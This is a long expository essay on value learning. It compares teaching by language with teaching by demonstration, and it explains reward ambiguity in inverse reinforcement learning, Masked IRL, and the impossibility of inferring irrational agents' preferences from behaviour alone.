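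However, hiding the features took away the vocabulary that teacher and learner shared and also kept the teacher from knowing the rule. A teacher who sees only plus and minus signs has no rule to put into words. The experiment therefore shows that language works well when the speaker knows the reason for a judgement and shares the terms for it with the listener. An owner who can't say why a shelf looks wrong is more like the teacher who sees only the signs.

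In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), a teacher clicked through 50 pictures of invented creatures to find out which ones belonged to a species, then explained the species to a student in a free-form online chat. Both then sorted 50 new creatures. The students, who had seen no examples, were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers and spent 57 seconds less learning on average, though some of that time difference may only reflect the teachers' clicking. Most of the teachers' relevant messages were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", or used words like "all" and "some".

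The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student and their own teacher disagreed about 11.1 of the 50 creatures, compared with 13.5 for a student and someone else's teacher for the same species. Students could also be confused when a teacher didn't use the obvious word for a feature. For example, one teacher described bugs without wings as being "like a worm".

### When teacher and learner see different things

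Sumers, Ho and Griffiths had found the weakness of language in an earlier version of the game, reported in *Show or Tell?* (2020). Objects in that version were worth from −10 to 10 points. Circles were good, squares were bad and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how good or bad a circle or square was. Pink circles were the most valuable for half the players, at 8 to 10 points, and yellow circles were the most valuable for the other half. The learner had time to visit only one of the four clusters, so it helped to know how much objects were worth as well as whether they were good.

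Teachers with "full" visibility saw two displays side by side, one with the value of every object and one with the shapes and colours the learner saw. Teachers with "partial" visibility saw only the values. The researchers analysed 164 pairs and compared them with 111 people who played alone.

| Teaching | What the teacher saw | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| None; the player saw the values | – | 168 |
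| Demonstration | Values only (partial) | 105 |
| Messages | Values, shapes and colours (full) | 100 |
| Demonstration | Values, shapes and colours (full) | 98 |
| Messages | Values only (partial) | 59 |
| None; the player saw shapes and colours | – | 59 |

Teachers who wrote messages scored 41 points lower when they could not see the learner's display, while demonstrators scored 7 points higher. These two changes differ by 48 points, with a standard error of about 14. Learners whose teachers wrote messages under this partial visibility did no better on average than people with no teacher. In the other three groups, teaching closed 36% to 42% of the gap between having no teacher and knowing every value.

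Language had no real advantage in score here even when the teacher could see everything (100 against 98), but learners taught by language and by demonstration learned different things. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much they valued each shape, colour and combination. Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher who could see everything weighted the most valuable combination of shape and colour correctly. If a demonstrator collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2, which a teacher could explain in a few words.

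Teachers who wrote messages also left things out. Many told the learner about the most valuable circles straight away and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. A demonstrator who plays well avoids worthless objects without having to think about teaching this. Similarly, an owner might never think to tell a robot not to store bleach next to the flour, but still never put it there.

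A household robot's owner is a little like a partial-visibility teacher, because the owner doesn't know which features the robot's cameras and software detect. That is a reason to use demonstrations, which the robot can interpret using whatever features it detects. But in both games the learner could see every feature that mattered and the teacher could not. A robot that can't tell an heirloom from any other bowl is missing such a feature itself, and neither experiment shows that demonstrations would help it.

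Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest combining the channels by starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting particular points in words. They didn't test this. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested a different combination, in which 120 people played video games whose rules they had to discover. Some had only their own experience, while others also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or a computer model. The advice helped people avoid dangerous objects and make important discoveries sooner. The researchers model the learner's belief in a theory T of the game, given experience E and language L, as

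P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

This is the same Bayesian rule a robot can use to learn from kitchen feedback, with an extra factor for what someone who believed T would be likely to say. A theory has to fit both the words and the events, so each can rule out theories that fit the other. Everyone in this study had experience to learn from, so the study measures what advice adds to experience, not how telling compares with showing.

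### How good demonstrations could be

Most demonstrators in both of Sumers's games played for points rather than to teach. In the 2020 game their scores didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to show what it was worth. The researchers looked for such teaching strategies and found no clear examples.

People give more informative demonstrations when they are trying to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe, and told some participants that another person would watch their path and use what they learned from it on a different grid. According to the abstract, people who were trying to teach changed their behaviour systematically, and standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learned more from them. The comparison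 with language may therefore be a little unfair to demonstrations, although it seems fair to what people did in an eight-second game. A system that watches people going about their lives gets the less informative kind of demonstration, because those people aren't trying to teach.

However, people who try to teach with examples can still leave out information the learner needs. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave 39 people one-sentence descriptions of six simple operations on lists, such as returning the last element. Participants had to teach a computer each operation with at most ten examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers then trained five program-writing systems on the examples. With an expert's examples, at least one system learned each operation with 100% accuracy. Most participants' examples were insufficient for most of the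 operations, and the systems did better with random ones. The instructions may have contributed by asking for as few examples as necessary, and participants never saw what the systems had learned. Even so, participants started with a description that would have been enough for another person, and most lost part of its meaning when they turned it into examples.

### Signals without a human vocabulary

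Language might do well in an experiment only because adults have already spent years learning words that suit the task, such as those for colours and shapes. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested this in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* by training neural networks that began without any shared signals.

In each of their games, every colour and every shape had a reward, and an object was worth the sum of the two. The three colours were worth −6, 0 and 6 in some order, and the three shapes −3, 0 and 3. A teacher network received the rewards and sent a signal to a student network, which had to pick the best of three objects. The teacher wasn't shown which objects the student would get, so the signal had to be useful for any three objects. In the main comparison, "language" was a string of up to ten symbols from a set of 80 that had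 no meaning at the start. A demonstration consisted of two examples, each with three objects and the teacher's choice among them. The researchers trained teacher and student together on 128,000 games, and the symbols came to mean whatever helped the student earn more reward.

With three colours and three shapes, students did better with demonstrations than with symbols when the rewards were in an order not used in training. With four or more of each, they did better with symbols. Their performance with symbols was about the same at four and five and slightly lower at six, while with demonstrations it kept falling.

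The result for easy tasks may reflect a shortage of training games more than any special strength of demonstrations. Three colours and three shapes allow only 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign the rewards, and training used 80% of them, or about 29. Students with symbols did as well as the others on those 29 and worse on the rest, which suggests that the symbols had become tied to particular cases. With six colours and six shapes, there are 518,400 assignments. In the 2023 human experiment, language did at least as well as demonstration even for the easiest rules, perhaps because people already know what "pink" means and don't have to learn it from 29 cases.

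Symbols had the advantage on harder tasks even though they allowed fewer possible signals than demonstrations did. Yu and colleagues calculated that four colours and four shapes allow billions of five-symbol messages but hundreds of billions of sets of five demonstrations. They also trained some teachers on only 5% of the reward assignments. Students who learned from these teachers' demonstrations did no better than chance, while students who received symbols did well above chance. In the run the researchers examined, the symbol-using teacher had sent only two different messages. A choice between two messages carries at most one bit, so the teacher must have sorted the reward assignments into two broad classes, such as those in which red tends to be good and those in which it doesn't.

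These symbols are much simpler than natural language. LaCroix's argument relies mostly on grammar, and a code with two messages has no useful grammar. The simulation supports a more modest claim, that an arbitrary sign, unlike an example, can stand for a generalisation. The sign still depends on a shared convention, which the networks learned by training together.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a more recent simulation, tests invented signs on rules with several steps. Capone trained one network to infer a grid-transformation rule from a few examples and send eight invented symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. On three-step rules that never came up in training, the second network got the whole grid right 15.8% or 19.1% of the time, depending on the training method. New receivers trained on messages shuffled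 between rules succeeded 0.4% of the time. The message for a two-step rule rarely contained the message for either step, so the code seems to have conveyed combined rules without combining signs as a sentence combines words. But because the success rate was low and the study has no demonstration condition, it is weak evidence that people could do without grammar.

Some evidence also comes from people who have lost most of their language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both performed at or near chance on several grammar tests. They also saw examples of number lists before and after a change and had to work out the rule behind it. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating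 logic and language*, the patients could also communicate the rules by gesture or sketch, and one drew the rule "reverse the numbers". The study tested only two patients, however, and both had used language for decades before their injuries, so language may have helped them acquire the concepts.

Wordless communication can be abstract. A drawing of a rule, for instance, stands for every list the rule applies to, not just one example. But the wordless feedback that AI systems usually get is about particular cases. When an owner moves a pan, prefers one shelf to another or clicks a thumbs-up, the system has to work out which feature of the case mattered.

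### From coloured shapes to values

In all these experiments, people taught small, artificial rules. In the games with points, the researchers set a correct value for every object, and the teacher could look it up. The rule stayed the same for all ten rounds, and the features that mattered were visible on the learner's screen. But nobody can look up how much weight a family should give to a teenager's privacy. The experiments are good evidence about how well people can pass on a rule when one exists, but they don't show whether someone could teach another person, or a machine, to be kind.

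The results might also differ for other kinds of knowledge. Sumers and colleagues point out that people teach music, dance, cooking and martial arts largely by demonstration, although all have large specialised vocabularies. Some human values may be more like these skills than like a rule about pink triangles. For example, a good host's sense of when to clear the plates could be easier to learn at a few dinners than from a description.

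Words for values are also less reliably shared than words for colours. Two people will nearly always pick out the same triangles as "pink", but they may divide an inheritance differently even if both call their division "fair". Teachers in the second 2023 experiment could see that the shared features had been removed from their screens, but when two people use the same word for different things, neither may notice. A few examples of what the speaker counts as fair could then be more informative than the word, and a system given only the word might confidently act on the wrong meaning.

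## Robot demonstrations: many objectives fit the same movements

In the games with coloured shapes, learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. Robots face a more basic version of this problem, called reward ambiguity, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. This is LaCroix's first objection to inverse reinforcement learning.

Ng and Russell treated ambiguity as a key issue for all three algorithms they published in 2000. The simplest case is a reward function that gives zero to everything. It fits any behaviour, because someone with that reward function has no reason to prefer one action to another.

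Ng and Russell also found an exact test for whether a reward function fits. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh state it for a list R that gives the reward of each state, meaning each situation the person can be in. R explains the observed policy π if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities when the person takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they continue as observed, so the condition means that no other action would lead to better states on average. Each row of the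 condition is a linear inequality, so the reward functions that satisfy it form a region with flat sides, which always includes the function that gives every state a reward of zero.

### One path and 143 degrees of objectives

With only two weights, the region is easy to work out. Suppose a person guides a robot arm as it carries a mug past a laptop. The person's reward for a path is w1 times its closeness to the table plus w2 times its distance from the laptop, and either weight can be negative. Three paths are possible:

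| Path | Closeness to the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 |

The person takes P. If they chose perfectly, P scores at least as high as both Q and R. Comparing P with Q gives 3w1 + 3w2 ≥ 2w1 + w2, which simplifies to w1 + 2w2 ≥ 0. Comparing P with R gives 2w1 + w2 ≥ 0.

Doubling both weights wouldn't change any choice, so only the direction of the pair (w1, w2) matters. The two inequalities narrow the possible directions from 360 degrees to about 143. If every direction was equally likely beforehand, the demonstration provided log₂(360/143), or about 1.3, bits of information.

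The weights (1, 1) and (−1, 3) both remain possible. The second pair describes someone who dislikes having the mug near the table but cares much more about the laptop. That person would score P at 6, R at 5 and Q at 1, so they would also choose P. One of the two weights is negative in about 37% of the remaining range, so the robot can't be sure that closeness to the table is good.

Now the furniture is moved, and the robot has to choose between two new paths. Path S scores 3 for closeness to the table and 0 for distance from the laptop, while path T scores 0 for closeness and 3 for distance. S is better if w1 is larger than w2, and T is better if w1 is smaller. S is better for exactly half of the remaining directions, just as it was for half of the full circle before the demonstration. The robot has gained 1.3 bits about the person's weights but no information about which path to take, and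 watching the person choose P more times wouldn't help.

### Choosing a candidate

An algorithm still has to return one reward function, so its designers add a rule for choosing one from the region. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng developed a related approach for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Researchers call these maximum-margin methods because they look for the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour outscores the next-best alternative by the widest margin. Designers also have to limit the size of the weights, because otherwise a method could widen the margin just by multiplying every weight by ten.

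In the desk example, a maximum-margin method that allows only weight pairs of length 1 picks equal weights. S and T then tie, so the weights give the robot no basis for choosing between them.

The choice depends heavily on which alternatives the method considers. Suppose there had also been a path U with closeness 3 and distance 2. P beats U only on distance from the laptop, by one unit, so U becomes the nearest rival. The method now picks the weights (0, 1), meaning that the person cares only about the laptop, and sends the robot along T. But a person with weights in the ratio 2 to 1 would also have chosen P over U, Q and R, and would want the robot to take S.

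Maximum-entropy methods use a model of behaviour instead. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called one version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. These methods assume that people choose paths by the same exponential formula Jeon and colleagues use, here with β = 1, and find the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the person takes P eight times in ten, and Q and R once each. P is then eight times as likely as Q or R, so its score must be higher than each of theirs by ln 8, or about 2.08. Both weights come out at about 0.69.

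The occasional worse choices help here, because their frequency shows how much better P is. A flawless demonstrator always takes P, so this information is missing. The method can then keep making P more probable by enlarging the weights in any direction well inside the surviving range, and it needs another rule to decide where to stop. A penalty on large weights would again give equal weights and a tie between S and T.

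Both methods give a definite answer, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that neither guarantees it is the person's own reward function. Researchers have no general agreement on how to choose, according to Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. If a robot outputs weights of (1, 1), those weights may reflect its designers' rule for breaking ties rather than the person's reward function.

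### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh describe four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one agent and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to another. Subtracting 1 from each number in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. Agents with these two reward functions would behave identically in every possible environment, so the difference is only one of units. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They put the all-zero reward function in the same class, because an agent that doesn't care about anything may happen to act as if it did, so no experiment can ever rule that function out.

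Unidentifiability is *experimental* when two reward functions fit everything the learner has seen equally well but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. Shehab and colleagues describe an agent that moves from A to B. It may like B, or it may dislike A. If a third place, C, later becomes available, an agent that only dislikes A might be just as happy at C as at B, while one that likes B would not.

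Ambiguity can also be harmless in one environment and harmful in the next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a person's policy when the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. (This is the same model of behaviour that many maximum-entropy methods use.) The learner can give each state s any value v(s) it likes, and the reward function

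f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will explain the policy π perfectly. Here λ is the size of the bonus for variety, and the sum runs over the states s′ that action a might lead to, weighted by their probabilities T.

This freedom exists because the policy gives fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy gives five probabilities for each state, but they must add up to 1, so only four are independent, or 400 in total. The other 100 numbers are the free values v(s). Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour combines how much a person likes an action now with how much they like where it leads.

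For example, a robot might learn a reward for turning left at the kitchen door, when its owner turns left only because the table is on that side. Both explanations fit the owner's movements in that kitchen, but the robot would go the wrong way in a kitchen with the table on the right.

### Moving the walls

A learner can reduce the harmful kind of ambiguity without words by watching the same person in situations where actions have different consequences. In the desk example, seeing the person choose once between S and T would rule out half the remaining directions, providing one more bit of information.

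Amin and Singh illustrate the idea with an agent in a maze that walks to square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less. The experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In their example, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how much compared with x.

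They also proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment without limit needs very few experiments. The first experiments pair up the states and let the agent stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. The agent then chooses between staying in a state for certain and accepting a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter finds the point at which the agent switches, which gives that state's value on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can run these searches for all the states at once, so about 27 experiments would be enough for 1,024 states and an accuracy of 1% of the scale.

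Nobody can rearrange a real kitchen so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best standard method they tried was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it misjudged most. The learner already knew what the agent would do from every square, so more demonstrations in that maze wouldn't have helped.

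Under the noisier model of behaviour, Cao and colleagues proved that observing a person in two environments can identify their reward function, apart from an added constant, if the reward function is the same in both and the environments differ sufficiently. Observing the person, or someone with the same reward function, in one environment at two different levels of patience (discount factors) can also be enough. With 100 states and 5 actions, two environments provide 500 equations for 200 unknown values. Rolland and colleagues showed how a researcher can test the condition before collecting any data, in this example by checking whether a certain matrix has rank 199, one less than the number of unknowns.

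Amin and Singh's method needs more than two environments because it learns from perfect choices, which show only which option is better. The frequencies of imperfect choices also show by how much. However, the two-environment proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in every state, which would take a great many observations in each environment. Small errors in those probabilities can also become large errors in the reward function if the two environments are nearly alike.

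A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Kim and colleagues published an analysis of this case in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it. If the reward function stays the same as the deadline approaches, the person's behaviour changes because they have less future to plan for. Comparing what someone does with ten steps left and with one step left can therefore separate what they like now from what they are working towards. In the simplest case, the result of every action is certain, the person can stay in the starting state, and they can reach every other state within d steps. A deadline d + 1 steps away is then long enough to separate the two.

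These theorems weaken LaCroix's argument from ambiguity. A learner can often change the setting without anyone using language, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't show that alignment requires it.

However, the theorems rely on strong assumptions. The learner has to know what every action leads to and how the person's choices relate to their reward function, and the person's values have to be the same in every environment. Inferring those values is harder when the person's mistakes follow patterns the learner doesn't know about.

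Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function if some part of the environment changes independently of anything the person does, as the weather does. For example, nothing the owner does in the kitchen affects the traffic noise outside, so their behaviour there can't show how much they dislike it. This wouldn't matter for a kitchen robot that can't affect the noise either, but it would matter for a system that controlled the traffic lights. An AI system with more control over the world than the people it learned from may therefore lack information it needs. A person could supply some of it by saying that they hate the noise, or by choosing between recordings of a quiet street and a busy one.

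### How many environments, and which ones

Experimenters can usually collect only a limited number of demonstrations in a limited set of environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Ali Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity as the volume of the region of weights that still fit the feedback. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity if paths in another environment differ in ways that no two paths in the first one do. For instance, if every path in a room passes the laptop at the same distance, no feedback about those paths can show how much the laptop matters.

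They then tested a method that first picks environments that complement each other and then picks the most useful feedback within each. They made 50 small grid worlds with the same reward function but different layouts, set aside 10 for testing, and repeated this 10 times. When the teacher used demonstrations, the method needed only about four environments on average, and the learned rewards led to perfect behaviour in the test worlds. The same amount of feedback drawn at random from all the environments gave clearly worse results. In a second set of worlds, which contained lava, the method performed almost perfectly.

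This is good evidence that a few well-chosen environments can be enough. It's weaker evidence that a robot could find them, because the teacher in these experiments already knew the true reward function and used it to pick the feedback. The reward was also a weighted sum of features that the learner knew about. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments a learner should request demonstrations in when it doesn't yet know the reward. This is most useful when rearranging the environment is much easier than getting another demonstration, as it often would be with a robot and a few pieces of furniture.

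### Acting while several objectives still fit

A robot may have to act before it can get more evidence about which reward function is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods for handling this into three groups. "Best-case" methods use any reward function that fits the demonstrations, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the behaviour that loses the least under whichever candidate is worst for it. "On-average" methods weight the candidates and choose the behaviour that does best on average across them.

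The worst-case approach can help a robot avoid a bigger mistake without identifying what the person values. Suppose the robot at the desk can choose S, T or a compromise path that scores 2 for closeness and 2 for distance. If the weight pair has length 1, choosing S or T could leave the person up to 4.0 points worse off than the best path would. The compromise could leave them at most 1.8 points worse off. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this approach can be too cautious and is often hard to compute.

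Averaging requires a prior, and a prior that looks neutral may not be. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all reward functions within a fixed range makes some behaviours more likely than others before the learner has seen anything. Similarly, in the desk example, if all directions of the weights are equally likely, the person has about a 40% chance of preferring P and a 30% chance each of preferring Q and R. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make every possible behaviour equally likely, and they derive a formula for the average of the reward functions that fit. These priors remove one bias, but treating all behaviours as equally likely is also an assumption about people, and usually a poor one, since few people would move a mug through a laptop screen.

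Other researchers narrow the set by assuming more about people. LaCroix argued that people's values change, and Shehab and colleagues consider reward functions that can change over time. Allowing change makes the ambiguity worse, because a new reward function could begin at every step. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes, and give an algorithm that always finds it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators. Someone has to state in advance how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, and the learner keeps only the reward functions that fit all of these limits. The set can shrink to reward functions that explain a perfect demonstrator's behaviour, even if the learner never sees one. But a reward function that gives everything the same value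 always fits the limits, so choosing a reward function still requires an extra rule.

All of these methods use information that the movements don't contain, such as a prior, a list of features or a limit on people's errors. Designers usually supply this information in advance, but a person could also give it on the spot, in a sentence.

### Masked IRL: adding a sentence

Suppose the person at the desk takes P and says only "laptop". If the robot interprets this to mean that only the laptop matters, then w1 must be 0. The word doesn't show whether the person wants the mug near the laptop or far from it, but the demonstration does, because someone who wanted it near would have taken Q. The robot can now infer that it should take T. The demonstration alone left a 143-degree range of objectives, and the word alone would have left two opposite ones.

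Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) built a system around this idea in *Masked IRL*. In their view, demonstrations show how to act and language specifies what is important. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug through a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. It represents each moment as 19 numbers for the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the objects and the person. With few demonstrations, a neural network can easily link the reward to the wrong numbers. For instance, if the person sat on the left in every demonstration, it might learn that paths on the right are good.

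The system first gives a language model, GPT-4o, the person's instruction and a description of the scene. The model returns a *mask*, a list of 19 ones and zeros that marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

An obvious way to use the mask would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but if the language model made a mistake, the robot would then lose information it needed. Hwang and colleagues instead add random noise to each irrelevant number during training and penalise the network if its reward changes. The training objective is

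L_IRL + λ · L_mask

The first term measures how badly the learned reward explains the demonstrations, using a maximum-entropy model. The second measures how much the reward changes when numbers the mask marks as irrelevant change, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The network learns to ignore those numbers, but it can still use one if that improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

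Demonstrations can also clarify the instruction. People often say things like "Stay away" without saying from what. The system then prompts another language model (GPT-5) with the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 generates a fuller instruction that would explain the difference between the paths. If the person's path swings wide around the table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table". When several completions fit, it can return them all.

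The researchers first tested the system with simulated people. Each cared about some combination of five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case of caring about none of them. The researchers mainly measured how often the learned reward function matched the simulated person's true preference between two new paths.

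The two baselines were LC-RL, an earlier method that feeds the instruction into the reward network without using a mask, and Explicit Mask, which deletes the numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods. To perform about as well as Masked IRL, LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations and Explicit Mask needed up to 33% more. Explicit Mask worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the ones GPT-4o produced, especially when there were many demonstrations. The language model's mistakes reduced Masked IRL's performance much less.

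The test of vague instructions used six simple preferences, each about one object. The researchers left out either the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"). GPT-5 found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions also led to better masks:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
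| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified from the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification helped mostly by removing irrelevant numbers, though it also removed a few relevant ones. On preferences that the system hadn't trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. That figure combines the effects of the mask and the clarification. Instructions that were clear from the start still produced better masks than clarified ones, so the demonstrations made up for only part of what the speaker had left out.

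Hwang and colleagues then had two experts move a real arm by hand, collecting 1,200 demonstrations that covered 50 preferences. The robot used its learned reward to choose among recorded paths. The shortfall between its chosen paths and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with LC-RL, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

The tasks were narrow. In the real-robot test, the experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had given them, so the study doesn't show how well the method would learn the experts' own preferences. The instructions also concerned features that the robot could already measure. The robot couldn't use a sentence about an heirloom bowl, because none of its 19 numbers represents who made the bowl.

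The experiments also don't measure how much language adds to demonstrations, because every version of the system received instructions. They show that a sentence is more useful when the system uses it to identify what matters than when it only feeds the sentence into the network. For this task, language was a convenient way to tell the robot what to pay attention to, but probably not the only one. The mask that the system makes from the sentence is a list of 19 ones and zeros, which a person could also provide by ticking boxes, or provide in part by pointing at the laptop. Hwang and colleagues suggest gaze and gestures as other possible sources.

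## Inferring the values of people who make mistakes

Watching someone in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity in their demonstrations if they choose well or make only random mistakes. But many mistakes follow patterns. People underestimate how long a job will take, give in to temptation and keep up habits they no longer enjoy. A system that learns from them has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

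### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, which here gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner, p, is the process, including all the person's biases and blind spots, that turns what they want into what they do. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. A pair is *compatible* with a person's policy if it produces exactly that policy.

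Suppose someone eats a slice of cake at home every night. Here are three explanations, with the pair that corresponds to each:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How they choose | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action | (p_g, R_π) |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | To avoid doing what they do | Always takes the worst action | (−p_g, −R_π) |
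| Creature of habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | (p_π, 0) |

The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The *greedy* planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and −p_g picks the action with the lowest. The *indifferent* planner p_π returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs of planners and reward functions degenerate, because anyone who knows the policy can construct them without learning anything else about the person.

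All three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere. If the person skips cake when they're ill, R_π gives 1 to skipping cake when ill. So moving the walls or the furniture doesn't help to tell the explanations apart, though it can reveal the values of a perfect demonstrator. But a household robot would need to know which explanation is true, because it should keep a cake-lover's kitchen stocked with cake and a cake-hater's free of it, while neither would be better for the creature of habit.

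The true explanation is probably more complicated. Suppose cake tonight is worth 0.5 to this person and feeling well tomorrow is worth 0.6, but they divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + d/2. (This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to model temptation.) A week in advance, the cake is worth 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, and feeling well the day after is worth 0.6/5, or 0.12, so the person plans to skip the cake. On the night itself, the cake is worth the full 0.5 and feeling well is worth only 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, so they eat it. Most people would find this explanation more reasonable than the other three, but it is still only one of the pairs that fit.

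### Any reward function fits

Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. For example, a person who eats cake could want only to collect stamps but have a planner that makes them eat cake anyway.

The theorem assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. It also applies to learners that use probabilities. A Bayesian learner needs to know the probability that a person with a given reward function would act as observed, which depends on the person's planner. Jeon and colleagues' exponential formula provides these probabilities only by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument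 that what ought to be can't be derived from what is without some further assumption.

Acting on the wrong reward function can be costly. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its score on the true reward function and the best score that any policy could get. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, in a closely related setting, that whatever policy π a system follows,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

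There is always some reward function under which the system's regret is at least half the worst regret possible. The system can't rule that function out, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

For example, suppose a robot buys between zero and seven cakes a week, and each cake is worth either 1 or −1 points to the owner. The worst possible mistake loses 7 points. If the robot buys k cakes, it falls short of the best outcome by 7 − k points for a cake-lover and by k points for a cake-hater. These shortfalls add up to 7, so at least one is 3.5 or more. Even if the robot cautiously buys three or four cakes, it could be 4 points short.

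### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The idea of a stamp collector who can't stop eating cake seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect this principle to solve the problem here too.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair gives the person's policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs need programs only slightly longer than the policy's. For the creature of habit, the program just has to add an instruction to ignore the reward function.

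Suppose the shortest program for everything the person would ever do is 1,000,000 bits long, the instruction to run a planner on a reward function takes 20 bits, and the instruction to ignore the reward takes 30. Describing any compatible pair of planner and reward function then takes at least 999,980 bits, and describing the creature of habit takes at most 1,000,030. The descriptions of the cake-lover and the cake-hater are also close to the minimum length.

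Reversing a pair also adds almost no complexity. If one person picks the best action according to R, then someone who picks the worst action according to −R behaves identically, and the program for the second person needs only a couple of extra minus signs. So even if a learner found the true pair, simplicity would give it little reason to prefer that pair to the reversed one, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against that goal.

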